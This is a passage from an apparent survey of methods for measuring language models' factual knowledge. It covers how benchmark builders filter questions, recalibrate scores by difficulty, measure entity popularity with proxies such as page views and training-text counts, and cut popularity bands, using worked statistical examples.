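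The 2 points combine several changes, some of which probably had opposite effects. Removing mastered questions lowers scores, while repairing faulty ones tends to raise them, as it did for SimpleQA Verified. Artificial Analysis could separate the effects by publishing each model's score on the questions the two versions share.

Claude Opus 5.5 led at the launch of version 1.1 with 48. Gemini 4 Carbon has since overtaken it:

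| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net score | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Opus 5.5, 48 | Claude Fable 5.1, 46 |
| Accuracy, by model and setting | Claude Fable 5.1 (max), 68% | Claude Fable 5.1 (xhigh), 67% | Claude Opus 5.5 (xhigh), 66% |

The best net score rose from 4.8 to 54 in about a year, even though the test became somewhat harder. In this case the models changed far more than the questions did. The risk of hiding progress is greater when a test's builder replaces mastered questions every few months, because each update removes some of the evidence. A model could learn thousands of new facts while its score on the current version stayed flat.

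Artificial Analysis also released a new public subset, which it calibrated to give results consistent with those on the private questions. It reports that net scores on the two sets correlate at 0.991 across 86 models, but the calibration makes that correlation less impressive.

### Rare failures on easy questions

Even a test made up of easy questions can select them by how models answered. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) aims to measure how reliably models do things that most people find simple, such as counting the mugs in a picture without steam rising from them. Few of the tasks test factual knowledge, and visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers, but the selection method could be used equally well for questions about facts.

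The builders, at Google, collected social media posts about elementary mistakes by leading models, then wrote similar questions. They tried each question four times on each of five models (two from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI). They kept a question only if at least one of the 20 attempts failed. Reviewers also had to agree that the task was simple, that people could solve it without expertise, and that a failure would look absurd.

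With 20 attempts, this filter keeps many questions that models nearly always get right. If each of the five models answers a question correctly 95% of the time, independently on each attempt, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. At 99% accuracy the chance is still 18%, so the filter mainly excludes questions that models practically never get wrong.

*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes the finished test as 544 questions in 136 families, each with one original question and three variants. The best five of 18 models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a family, they averaged 85.8%, and the top model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

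These percentages cover simple tasks that at least one of five models failed in May or June 2026 and that reviewers found embarrassing to fail, plus variants of those tasks. Success across all the simple tasks people give to models is probably higher, because the builders discarded tasks that none of the five models failed. The difference between success on a single try and consistent success is more informative, because both numbers come from the same questions. A company that wants to automate a simple task thousands of times a day needs to know the rate of consistent success.

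### Why builders filter anyway

Older tests such as TriviaQA no longer distinguish well between the strongest models, and a question that every model answers correctly adds nothing to a comparison. For example, Artificial Analysis scores models on only 40 of the 70 research-level physics problems in CritPt v2. It removed the 30 that seven leading models solved in all five attempts. GPT-6 Astra gets 72% on the remaining 40, and Kimi K3.1 Pro gets 45%.

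If both models also solved all 30 of the removed problems, their scores on the full set would be 84% and 69%, a gap of 15 points. The filter makes the gap look nearly twice as large, but this is not stronger evidence that one model is better, since the same 40 problems account for the whole difference in either case. Filtering helps because the builder can use the money saved by dropping 30 uninformative problems to run more hard ones. It also delays the point at which every strong model scores near 100% and the test can no longer rank them.

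So filtering is a sensible way to build a test for ranking strong models, as long as it doesn't disadvantage one of them in particular. But the score no longer estimates the share of facts a model knows. In the example, A's score of 0% is compatible with knowing 10%, 70% or 95% of the population. CritPt is easier to interpret because Artificial Analysis reports how many problems it removed and how models did on them.

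### Recalibrating by difficulty

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, propose treating a benchmark as a distribution of questions by difficulty, from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest). If s(z) is a model's expected accuracy on questions of difficulty z, the ordinary score is the average of s(z) over the benchmark's questions. An evaluator can instead average s(z) over a chosen target distribution, such as the mix of difficulties expected in actual use.

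The researchers place questions on the scale using item response theory, a method from educational testing. Its simplest form gives the chance that model j answers question i correctly as σ(θⱼ − bᵢ), where θⱼ is the model's ability, bᵢ is the question's difficulty, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. For most benchmarks, they fit this formula to the answers of 12 models with 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters.

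In an invented example, a filtered benchmark contains mostly hard questions, while the evaluator cares mostly about easy ones.

| Difficulty | Share of benchmark | Share of target | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (0) | 10% | 50% | 95% | 85% |
| Medium (0.5) | 30% | 30% | 70% | 65% |
| Hard (1) | 60% | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Benchmark average | | | 42.5% | 52.0% |
| Target average | | | 72.5% | 70.0% |

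Y leads by 9.5 points on the benchmark but trails by 2.5 on the target. Sun and colleagues prove that the gap between the models can change by at most L × W between the benchmark and the target, where W is the average distance that questions would have to move along the difficulty scale to match the target, and L is the steepest rate at which the gap changes with difficulty. In the example, W is 0.4 and L is 50 points per unit of difficulty, so the limit is 20 points. The benchmark is certain to rank the two models correctly only if they differ by more than 20 points on the target.

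When the evaluator has no particular target, the paper recommends spreading questions evenly from easy to hard. Of the 25 benchmarks it examines, 10 differ from that even spread by at least 0.10, a tenth of the whole scale. ScienceQA is the furthest off, at 0.178. Eight benchmarks have no questions across a stretch of at least a tenth of the scale, so a model could improve there without its score changing. The paper offers one procedure for moving a benchmark closer to a chosen target and another that uses a language model to rewrite questions to fill the gaps. Adding three new questions to each of eight benchmarks reduced the combined size of the three largest gaps by 21% to 39%.

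The 25 benchmarks include science and medical exams but not SimpleQA, PopQA or similar tests of recall. A uniform spread of difficulty would make a recall test more balanced, but the score would still not be the share of facts a model knows. Estimating that share would require knowing how difficulty is distributed among all the facts in the population, which cannot be learned from a filtered test.

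Recalibration also cannot correct for a filter that targets one model. If the builder kept only the questions A missed, A scores 0% on what remains, and no weighting of those questions will raise its average. The item response formula cannot describe this case, because it gives two models of equal ability the same chance of answering any given question correctly.

A better remedy is to keep the discarded questions and test models on a random sample of them. In the example, B scores 40% on the 3,000 kept questions and about 83% on the 7,000 discarded ones. Weighting these scores by 0.3 and 0.7 gives B an overall accuracy of 70%. A scores 0% on the kept questions and 100% on the discarded ones, so its overall accuracy is also 70%. A sample of 500 discarded questions would be enough to estimate B's overall accuracy to within about 2.3 points.

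## Measuring how well known a fact is

Test builders separate famous facts from obscure ones using popularity proxies, which measure three different things. Some measure public attention, or how often people look something up. Others measure documentation, or how much reference works record about it. Others measure pretraining exposure, or how often it appears in the text a model learned from. Exposure is closest to what a model had the chance to learn, but most companies keep their training text secret. Builders therefore tend to measure attention or documentation and assume that exposure rises and falls with it.

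### Page views and votes

Page views count how often people open an entity's Wikipedia article. They measure attention, are free to look up, and have been a standard choice since PopQA adopted them. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* uses them because it compares 22 models from different developers, and page views do not depend on any one model's training data.

Shared names are one source of error. *To Know or Not To Know?* (2024), a study of ambiguous names, counts views separately for each meaning of a word such as "Jaguar", because the car company and the animal have different articles. A script that matches names to articles can easily assign the animal's views to the company, or the reverse.

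News can also distort the count. Suppose a village's article gets 100 views a month for ten years, plus 60,000 in the week after a train crash there. Its total of 72,000 views averages 600 a month, although most of those readers wanted to know about the crash. The monthly median, 100 views, would be a better guide. A short window makes the problem worse, and some studies use only one month or year. Counting only views of the English article also leaves out readers in other languages.

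The number of votes on a site such as IMDb measures attention among that site's users, and the data is free where the site publishes it. But rivers and chemical compounds have no votes, and a thousand votes for a film on one site may reflect a quite different level of fame from a thousand for a book on another.

### Links, statements and citations

Another free measure is sitelinks, roughly the number of Wikipedia's language editions that have an article on an entity. The count reflects how widely an entity is documented, and a week of news barely affects it. It is also coarse, so a single extra article can move an entity a long way up the ranking. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT where basketball players were born. The median was 9 sitelinks for players it got right and 7 for those it got wrong.

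Builders can also count the statements about an entity in a knowledge graph, or its incoming links, which are the facts that have the entity as their object. Countries and large cities have many incoming links because many people and companies are located in them. *Strong Heuristics for Named Entity Linking* (2022) tries Wikidata's identification numbers as a proxy for popularity. Wikidata assigns these numbers in order, so a low number means the entity entered the database early.

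Counts like these depend on what editors chose to record and on how the graph was built. If a volunteer uploads a register of lighthouses with 20 statements each, the lighthouses will look better known than many novelists.

The number of citations is a natural measure of how well known an academic paper is. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026), which tests whether models can name a paper's authors, compares citations with Google search hits and with counts in the training text of OLMo 2, an open model. Citations are a weaker measure of how well known a researcher is. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* reports that a leading model can respond entirely differently when asked about two researchers with similar citation counts. The model reliably recognizes researchers whose work had a broad impact, but often fails to recognize those whose citations are spread over many incremental papers.

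### Counts in training text

Counting mentions in the training text measures exposure directly, but this is possible only for the few models whose developers publish that text. Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, is a poor substitute. As *Dreaming Up Authors* points out, developers filter it so heavily that the training text differs substantially from the raw archive.

Even with the right text, a program that searches for a name will count some wrong passages and miss some right ones. "Buffalo" can be a city, an animal or a football team, and an article about the team may call it "the Bills" or "the team". *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan et al., 2025) measured the problem on English Wikipedia, using software that works out from context which entity each phrase refers to. A language model then judged samples of the passages found. At least 97% of the passages found this way were about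 the right entity. As searches by name returned more passages, that share fell to 84% for a case-sensitive search for the entity's main name and to 27% for a search that ignored case and included aliases.

A count that leaves out aliases misses real mentions, such as "Boeing" for Boeing Commercial Airplanes, an example from *From Data to Knowledge* (2025). But when Gottesman and colleagues included aliases in their tests, the extra false matches outweighed the extra true ones.

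Working out references from context takes a lot of computation. Eight high-end graphics processors took five days to annotate 3.6 billion tokens (words or parts of words). At that rate, one processor would need about 225 years to annotate a training set of 7.4 trillion tokens.

*Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) separates how often an entity appears under any name from how often it appears under the particular name in the question. In Pythia-12B, an older open model, both frequencies are associated with accuracy, but the entity's total frequency predicts it better.

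### Page views compared with exposure

Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) provide the most direct check on page views in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*. They indexed the whole training set of two open OLMo models, which has 7.4 trillion tokens and takes up about 27 terabytes. The indexing took seven days on 16 machines with 380 processor cores each, and the project needed about 100 terabytes of storage.

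One study drew 5,000 entities at random from Wikidata for each of five types: people, locations, organizations, works of art and products. It used GPT-4.1 to remove ambiguous aliases, such as "us" for the United States of America. It then counted how often each entity's name and remaining aliases appeared in the training text, and kept the 200 entities of each type that appeared least often and the 200 that appeared most often, for 2,000 in all.

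The page-view totals cover July 2015 to the end of 2024, when the training text ends. Including later visits could be misleading, because interest in some subjects, such as Greenland, may have risen since. The table gives the rank correlation between page views and exposure, which would be 1 if both put entities in the same order and about 0 if the orders were unrelated.

| Type | All 400 | 200 least exposed | 200 most exposed |
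|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.820 | 0.003 | 0.557 |
| Locations | 0.826 | −0.022 | 0.701 |
| Organizations | 0.732 | 0.119 | 0.280 |
| Works of art | 0.713 | 0.137 | 0.160 |
| Products | 0.688 | 0.269 | 0.343 |
| Average | 0.755 | 0.101 | 0.408 |

Mozafari and colleagues conclude that exposure and page views agree strongly overall, but that page views appear to become unreliable for obscure entities. Both conclusions depend on which entities the researchers kept.

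Keeping only the extremes raises the overall correlation. If page views perfectly separated the two groups but ordered the entities within each group at random, the rank correlation across all 400 would still be 0.75, almost exactly the average in the table. So the overall figure mostly shows that page views can separate the most mentioned 4% of entities from the least mentioned 4%, which is easy.

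The same choice lowers the correlation inside each group, an effect known as range restriction. Height, for example, predicts weight fairly well among adults in general but poorly among adults whose heights are within an inch of each other. If the correlation across all 5,000 entities of a type were 0.5 and both measures followed bell curves on a logarithmic scale, keeping only the top and bottom 4% would raise the overall correlation to roughly 0.75 and lower it to about 0.2 inside each group. The published averages are not far from that pattern, so the correlation across ordinary entities could well be moderate, but only data on the missing 4,600 entities of each type could show whether it is.

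The long tail probably explains why the least exposed group does so much worse than the most exposed, which the bell-curve example cannot explain. The most exposed entities may differ from one another by factors of a hundred or more, while the least exposed differ by only a handful of mentions, so a few false matches can completely reorder the least exposed entities. Any of these that lack a Wikipedia article are also tied at zero page views. Page views are good enough to put an entity in a broad band, but not to rank entities within the tail.

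### Asking the model

Mozafari and colleagues also had the OLMo models themselves estimate how popular each entity was. In one version, the model scored each entity from 0 to 1,000. In the other, it chose the more popular of two entities, and a statistical model turned the choices into a ranking. The pairwise comparisons took about 4.8 million prompts.

The comparisons by the larger model, with 32 billion parameters, had an average correlation with exposure of 0.795 across all the entities, 0.308 among the least exposed and 0.509 among the most exposed. Each is higher than the corresponding figure for page views, and the comparison is fair because range restriction affects both measures in the same way. But part of the model's advantage may come from errors shared with the exposure count. If an obscure person has a common name, the count includes the namesakes, and the model may also overrate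 how well known the person is.

Letting a model judge which facts in its own test are well known is risky. If it rates facts as obscure when it knows little about them, its score on "obscure" facts will be low almost by definition, as it would be if the test's builder kept only questions the model had missed. Two models would also sort the questions differently, so their scores on obscure facts could not be compared. A separate open model could do the sorting, but its developer's choice of training text would then affect everyone's results.

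Models' own popularity estimates are also less useful than outside counts for predicting whether a model's answer is right. Ni and colleagues found that the model's confidence alone predicted this correctly 77.1% of the time. Adding the model's popularity estimates raised this to 79.0%, and adding sitelinks and counts from Wikipedia raised it to 83.7%.

### Why correlations differ between studies

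Two other studies from 2026 compare page views with something closer to exposure, and their results are far apart.

| Study | Page views compared with | Entities | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozafari and colleagues | Mentions in 7.4 trillion tokens of training text | 2,000 from the two extremes | 0.76 |
| Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* | Mentions in about 100 million tokens of Wikipedia | 35,868 | 0.35 |
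| Zhang and colleagues | Incoming links in a graph of 432,562 facts | The same 35,868 | 0.24 |
| *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* | Probability that each of 22 models assigns to the entity's name | Answer options from question datasets | 0.70 on average |

Zhang and colleagues studied which facts a model loses when its developer updates others, using incoming links to measure popularity. Incoming links and mentions had a rank correlation of 0.31.

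Their text sample is about 74,000 times smaller than the OLMo training set. In so little text, many entities appear only once or twice, and which ones do depends on chance. ESPN and Dell Technologies each had at least 15 incoming links in the graph but appeared only once in the sample. The page views covered only 2024. The researchers kept only entities with at least one link, one mention and one view, which removed 40% of those they had matched to Wikidata. The removed entities were probably the most obscure, so this is another case of range restriction. All of this lowers the correlations, which are best read as a minimum for how well the underlying quantities agree.

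The 0.70 correlation has different problems. The researchers measured how predictable each entity's name was to a model, averaged over the tokens in the name. A name made of ordinary words can be predictable even if the model has learned nothing about the entity. GPT-4o supplied the wrong answer options, following instructions to mix famous, moderately known and obscure names, and that wide spread in popularity raises the correlation. The popularity scores are also relative to the other options in the same question, so the same person can score 1.0 in one question and 0.3 in another.

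The correlation rises with model size, from 0.51 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.85 for the largest. (The 22 published values average 0.67, slightly below the stated mean.) Larger models may simply be better at identifying which names are common, so the rise doesn't show that page views measure exposure more accurately for them.

The correlation between page views and exposure depends on the entities, so a builder should measure it on a random sample from the test's own frame, including the middle of the popularity range, rather than look up a single value.

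### Composite scores

Some builders combine several proxies in the hope that their errors cancel. Maharjan and Liu (2026), in *ShadowBench*, use a fixed formula:

S = 0.5V + 0.3R + 0.2L

Here V, R and L are an entity's percentile ranks, within its own field, for page views, number of references and article length. The researchers chose the weights by judgment and gave page views the most weight because they regard public interest as the strongest signal of exposure.

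The formula combines how much attention a person gets with how well they are documented. A television actor with many readers and a thin article (V = 0.95, R = 0.40, L = 0.40) scores 0.675, while a retired actor with fewer readers and a thorough article (0.50, 0.90, 0.80) scores 0.68. Because these scores are nearly equal, they cannot help explain why a model does better on one actor than on the other. The percentile ranks are also calculated within each field, so the top 10% of tennis players and the top 10% of actors may differ greatly in actual fame.

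*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) learned the weights from data instead. It combined seven statistics, including page views, links, references and article length, using the weights that best predicted how 34 models had answered 51,000 questions. It then added weights for the type of entity and for the relations in the question, since more people know who recorded an album than which label released it.

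The resulting score estimates how hard a question is for models of that generation, not how well known its subject is. The accuracy of those models went into the score, so using the score to show that models know less about unpopular things would be circular. It is also only a modest predictor, with a rank correlation of −0.40 with the points models earned on questions held back from the fitting. Adjusting for difficulty changed average accuracy across 25 models from 45.30% to 45.25% and reduced the typical variation between repeated runs from 2.57 to 2.45 points. The adjustment hardly seems worth the complexity for a test that draws its questions at random.

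### Whose popularity counts

A question about a fact involves a subject, a relation and an answer, and these can differ greatly in popularity. PopQA uses the subject's page views. Zhang and colleagues use the answer's incoming links, and acknowledge that this is not the frequency of the whole fact. The choice of measure would reverse the popularity ranking of many questions about birthplaces. For example, the birthplace of a minor player born in Chicago is an obscure fact if popularity is measured by the player, but a popular one if it is measured by the city. In the basketball data from Ni and colleagues, the median birthplace among correct answers had 132 sitelinks, while the median player had 9.

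The relation matters as well. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) counts how often the subjects and objects of a relation appear together in the training text of open models. A model is more likely to represent a relation internally in a simple, regular way when the average count for that relation is higher.

The most specific measure is how often the subject and the answer appear together. Gottesman and colleagues trained small models on Wikipedia and tested them on PopQA. The number of passages mentioning both entities tracked accuracy better than the number mentioning either one, and better than either one's page views. The same held for models trained on broader text. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) also finds that, across many languages, a fact's frequency in the training text strongly predicts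 whether a model recalls it.

Ni and colleagues likewise report that how often two entities appear together is the strongest predictor, but their results on films are more mixed. They asked models who directed each film, then correlated accuracy with the popularity of the film, the director and the pair, holding the other two constant each time. For Llama-3-8B, the correlation was 0.22 for the pair, 0.20 for the film and −0.02 for the director. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was slightly higher for the film (0.32) than for the pair (0.29). The director's popularity therefore adds almost nothing once the other two are known. An earlier study, *Evaluating the Factuality of Large Language Models using Large-Scale Knowledge Graphs* (2024), found no strong correlation between accuracy and either the page views or the number of links of the entities in a fact, possibly because entity-level measures were too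 coarse to detect one.

Counting pairs also has a weakness, because a passage can mention both names without stating the fact. A film's producer may appear beside its title as often as the director does, and Ni and colleagues suggest that this is why models sometimes give the producer's name. A test builder without access to training text can count the Wikipedia articles that mention both entities, as Ni and colleagues did, or count the short paths between the two in Wikidata, as in *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models* (2024).

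For most tests, it makes sense to set the bands by the subject's popularity, which is easy to measure, and to record the pair count as a second variable. Without the pair count, questions about famous people's least-known relatives would be in the head band with no indication that the facts themselves are rare.

### How errors in the proxy flatten the gap

When a proxy puts entities in the wrong band, the difference between bands looks smaller than it is. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly in a popular band and 30% in an obscure band of equal size, and the proxy misplaces 20% of the items in each. The band labeled popular is then 80% popular items and 20% obscure ones:

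0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%

If a model correctly answers 30% of questions about obscure facts and 90% about well-known ones, and 20% of the facts in each of two equal bands are misplaced, its measured accuracy on the band labeled obscure is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 90%, or 42%. The measured gap between the bands is 36 points instead of the true 60, while the overall average remains 60%. In general, if a share e of each band is misplaced, the true gap is multiplied by 1 − 2e.

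The correlation between the proxy and true exposure determines how many items end up in the wrong band. The next table assumes that both follow bell curves and that the builder splits the items at the median.

| Correlation of proxy with exposure | Items misplaced | "Popular" band | "Obscure" band | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0% | 90% | 30% | 60 |
| 0.81 | 20% | 78% | 42% | 36 |
| 0.50 | 33% | 70% | 50% | 20 |
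| 0.30 | 40% | 66% | 54% | 12 |

If a proxy's correlation with actual popularity is 0.3, similar to the correlations Zhang and colleagues found, a model that knows three times as much about popular things as obscure ones would appear to do only slightly better on the popular ones. A small gap between popularity bands is therefore weak evidence that a model handles obscure facts well, unless the test's builder has checked the proxy.

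These figures somewhat overstate how much misplaced items distort the results of a real test. Most misplaced items lie close to the boundary, where accuracy is usually between the two extremes, so misplacing them changes the averages less. Leaving out the middle of the range also helps, since few items are measured badly enough to cross from one end to the other.

When the obscure band is much larger, misplaced items mainly distort the measured accuracy of the popular band. For example, suppose a test has 1,000 popular items with a true accuracy of 90% and 9,000 obscure items with a true accuracy of 30%. If 20% of the popular items and 2% of the obscure ones are placed in the wrong band, measured accuracy falls to 79% in the popular band but rises only to 31% in the obscure band.

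A builder who knows the share of items placed in the wrong band can correct the shrunken gap. If the bands are equal in size and 20% of items are misplaced, dividing the observed gap of 36 points by 0.6 recovers the original 60. To estimate the share, the builder could count mentions of a few hundred items in an open training set, checking by hand for shared names, and see how many items change bands.

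## How accuracy changes with popularity, and how the bands are cut

Language models answer questions about well-known things more accurately than questions about obscure ones. Two studies that first appeared in 2022 showed this but reached different conclusions about how much larger models would help with the obscure ones. They also defined "obscure" differently, which may explain much of the disagreement.

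### Counting the documents behind an answer

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, took questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions and counted how many training documents mention both the subject of each question and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They dropped any question with a count of zero, assuming that their software had made a mistake.

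The document counts are rough. When the researchers read one counted document for each of 300 TriviaQA questions, 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. Accuracy still rises steadily with the count. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), answered 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when about 10 documents supported the answer and more than 55% when about 10,000 did.

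Questions about rare facts might just be harder, so Kandpal and colleagues checked this in two ways. People who could see the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, the opposite of the models' pattern. The researchers also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents that supported a sample of TriviaQA questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had lost many documents. It barely changed on those that had lost only a few, because neither version did well on them. This is good evidence that exposure causes the difference.

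For Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 supporting documents, the accuracy of the BLOOM models rose almost linearly with the logarithm of their size. Kandpal and colleagues extended this line and estimated that matching human accuracy would take more than 10¹⁸ parameters, over five million times as many as BLOOM-176B has. (Their introduction gives a figure a thousand times smaller.) Such a long extrapolation is fragile because, if accuracy follows an S-shaped curve, a line fitted to the lower part can greatly overstate the size needed.

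### PopQA

*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) introduced PopQA, a set of 14,267 questions covering 16 relations, such as occupation, director and capital. On the 4,000 questions whose subjects had the fewest Wikipedia page views, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 15%, one with 20 billion scored 16%, and OpenAI's much larger GPT-3 scored 19%. Accuracy rose much more with model size for subjects with over 10,000 monthly views. The researchers concluded that larger models mainly learn more popular facts, and that models of a practical size would learn little of the long tail. Kandpal and colleagues, by contrast, found that increasing model size helped greatly with rare facts.

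The rise from 15% to 19% may understate the difference between the models. The prompts for the smaller models included 15 example questions with answers before each test question, while GPT-3's prompts included none, to save money.

PopQA's tail also leaves out many of the most obscure subjects in Wikidata. A plain random draw would have produced too few popular subjects to analyze, so Mallen and colleagues favored them. They kept a fact only if f > exp(8R − 6), where R is a random number between 0 and 1 and f is how often the subject's names appear in an 800-megabyte sample of web text. If f is a simple count, a fact has a 75% chance of being kept if its subject appears once, is always kept if the subject appears eight times, and is never kept if the subject doesn't appear. The sample was about 1/380 of the full 305-gigabyte collection, so a subject would need roughly 380 mentions in the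 collection to average one in the sample.

### Newer models on the same questions

*Let the Gate Decide* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports PopQA scores for two recent models, with the questions divided by page views into four nearly equal groups.

| Subject's monthly page views | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next |
|---|---|---|
| 2–235 | 42.2% | 29.5% |
| 235–975 | 44.2% | 26.9% |
| 975–5,784 | 51.7% | 36.3% |
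| Over 5,784 | 71.5% | 65.5% |
| All questions | 52.4% | 39.6% |

The lowest group has 3,559 questions, nearly the same set as the 4,000 on which GPT-3 scored 19%. DeepSeek's model scores more than twice as high, so models have improved on PopQA's tail far more than the 2022 results suggested. Size may not be the main reason, because DeepSeek's model has large lookup tables, separate from the rest of its network, in which it looks up short sequences of words. Setting those tables to zero lowers its overall score by 36.8 points.

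The gap between popular and obscure subjects is still large, at 29 points for DeepSeek and 36 for Qwen. Qwen does better on the least popular group than on the next one up. The difference is 2.7 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 2.1, so it is probably not due to chance. Some questions about obscure subjects may be easier to guess.

### Which items count as the tail

Test builders divide a range of popularity into bands in three main ways. One is a fixed threshold, often a power of ten. For example, researchers often use a "long-tail" subset of PopQA with 1,399 entities, which *KARLA* (2026) describes as those with fewer than 100 views a week. The limit is probably 100 views a month, since 3,559 PopQA questions are about subjects with 235 or fewer monthly views.

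Another way is to take a percentage of the items, such as the bottom and top fifths that *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) compares. The third is to rank items by popularity and cut where the running total reaches a given share of all the popularity, as Sun and colleagues did with votes for films. The same PopQA questions give very different tails under these rules:

| Definition of the tail | Questions | Share of PopQA |
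|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 monthly views | 1,399 | 10% |
| Bottom fifth of questions | 2,853 | 20% |
| The 4,000 least popular | 4,000 | 28% |
| Last third of all page views | Probably at least 10,700 | At least 75% |

The last row is an estimate. The three less popular groups in the previous table together have at most 25 million monthly views. That is less than a third of the total if subjects in the top group average more than about 14,000 monthly views, which seems likely because the group starts at 5,784 and includes the most famous subjects in the test.

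Fixed thresholds make two tests easier to compare, as long as both use the same popularity proxy from the same period. Percentages of items guarantee enough questions in each band, but the bands shift whenever the list changes. If a builder adds a million obscure villages, items that were in the tail move to the middle without becoming any better known. Shares of total popularity reflect where people's attention goes, but they depend heavily on a few very popular items.

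*Beyond Questions* uses another rule, ranking entities by their number of Wikidata statements and splitting them into three groups of exponentially growing size. Readers cannot tell from the label "tail" alone which of these rules a builder used.

### Whether the tail improved

The cut can also change the conclusion about progress. Suppose a model's accuracy on facts of popularity L, the base-10 logarithm of monthly page views, is

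accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−2(L − t)))

where t is the popularity at which the model gets half the questions right. An older model has t = 4, or 10,000 views, and a newer one has t = 3, or 1,000 views.

| Monthly views | L | Older model | Newer model | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.2% | 1.8% | 1.6 |
| 100 | 2 | 1.8% | 11.9% | 10.1 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 11.9% | 50.0% | 38.1 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 50.0% | 88.1% | 38.1 |
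| 100,000 | 5 | 88.1% | 98.2% | 10.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 6 | 98.2% | 99.8% | 1.6 |

With equal numbers of questions at each level, an evaluator who defines the tail as facts with 10 views finds that accuracy rises by 1.6 points and might report that the tail has hardly improved. If the evaluator instead includes everything up to 1,000 views, accuracy on the tail rises from 4.7% to 21.2%, and the evaluator would report substantial progress.

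The size of the improvement also depends on whether it is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. At 100 views, the newer model gives more than six times as many correct answers as the older one, although its accuracy is only 10 points higher. At a million views, its accuracy is less than 2 points higher, but it gives one-seventh as many wrong answers.

A curve like this could reconcile the two early studies. Most of PopQA's tail may have been on the flat lower part of the curve for 2022 models, and the rare facts that Kandpal and colleagues took from Natural Questions may have been on the part where accuracy begins to climb. Nobody has tested this directly, because the studies used different models, questions and measures of popularity.

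The general shape has better evidence. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, then scored whether the references were real and relevant. For 16 of the models, an S-shaped curve based on model size and the number of published works on the topic explains 60% of the variation in scores. Larger models also recalled less-cited papers. The median correct reference had 2,419 citations for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for Llama 3.1 405B.

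However, the fitted curve is much gentler than the one in the example, with a slope of 0.46 for each tenfold increase in published works, compared with 2 for each tenfold increase in page views. DeepSeek's PopQA scores imply a slope of roughly 0.5. Gains are spread more evenly along gentler curves, so the choice of cut matters less than the example suggests. But errors in the popularity proxy flatten both measured slopes, so accuracy probably rises more steeply with true exposure.

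*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* also finds the largest gains on questions of middling difficulty. It sorts questions into seven tiers, and a tenfold increase in model size adds 7 points on the easiest tier, 30 on the fourth and 2 on the hardest. This is weaker evidence for the curve, because the paper used six reference models' answers to assign questions to tiers. A question enters the easiest tier only if a model with half a billion parameters gets it right, which leaves larger models little room to improve.

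### Relations that are easy to guess

Accuracy on obscure facts can be high because the answers are easy to guess. Mallen and colleagues found that accuracy on "In what country is …?" was high at every level of popularity, while accuracy on "Who was the director of …?" rose steeply with popularity. A place's name often hints at its country, and "red" is often a correct guess for a question about color. In EntityQuestions, another test built from Wikidata, the question sometimes contains the answer, as when it asks for the capital of the canton of Marseille-Belsunce, which is Marseille. Questions like this made accuracy on capitals U-shaped, with high scores for both the least and the most popular places.

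These relations flatten the overall gradient, especially if they are more common among obscure subjects. Suppose a model answers 90% of country questions correctly in both bands, but its accuracy on director questions is 80% for popular films and 10% for obscure ones. Country questions make up 10% of the popular band and 60% of the obscure band.

| | Popular band | Obscure band | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
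| Country questions | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Director questions | 80% | 10% | 70 |
| All questions, as drawn | 81% | 58% | 23 |
| All questions, 35% about countries in both bands | 83.5% | 38% | 45.5 |

The gap of 23 points mostly reflects the mix of questions. Giving both bands the same mix nearly doubles the gap, but the result still depends on which mix the evaluator picks. Showing a separate curve for each relation is more informative. An evaluator can also estimate how much guessing contributes by checking how often the most common answer to each relation is right.

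Guessing may account for much of the 15% to 19% that the early models scored on PopQA's tail. If so, the larger models may have scored only slightly higher because all the models knew almost none of those facts and guessed about equally well.

### The same question about two entities

*COMPARISONQA* (Zong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) holds the question constant and changes only the entity. It pairs popular and obscure entities of the same type from DBpedia, and uses GPT-4o mini to write one question that applies to both. For instance, two universities could share a question about where "this university" is located. The dataset has 283,455 four-option multiple-choice questions. An entity's popularity is the number of relationships it has in DBpedia, and the popular and obscure groups each account for a third of all relationships.

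All 16 models in the study did worse on the obscure entities. With example questions in the prompt, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 93.9% to 86.5% and Llama-3 8B's from 75.6% to 61.0%. The wording and relation are the same in each pair of questions, so they cannot explain the drop.

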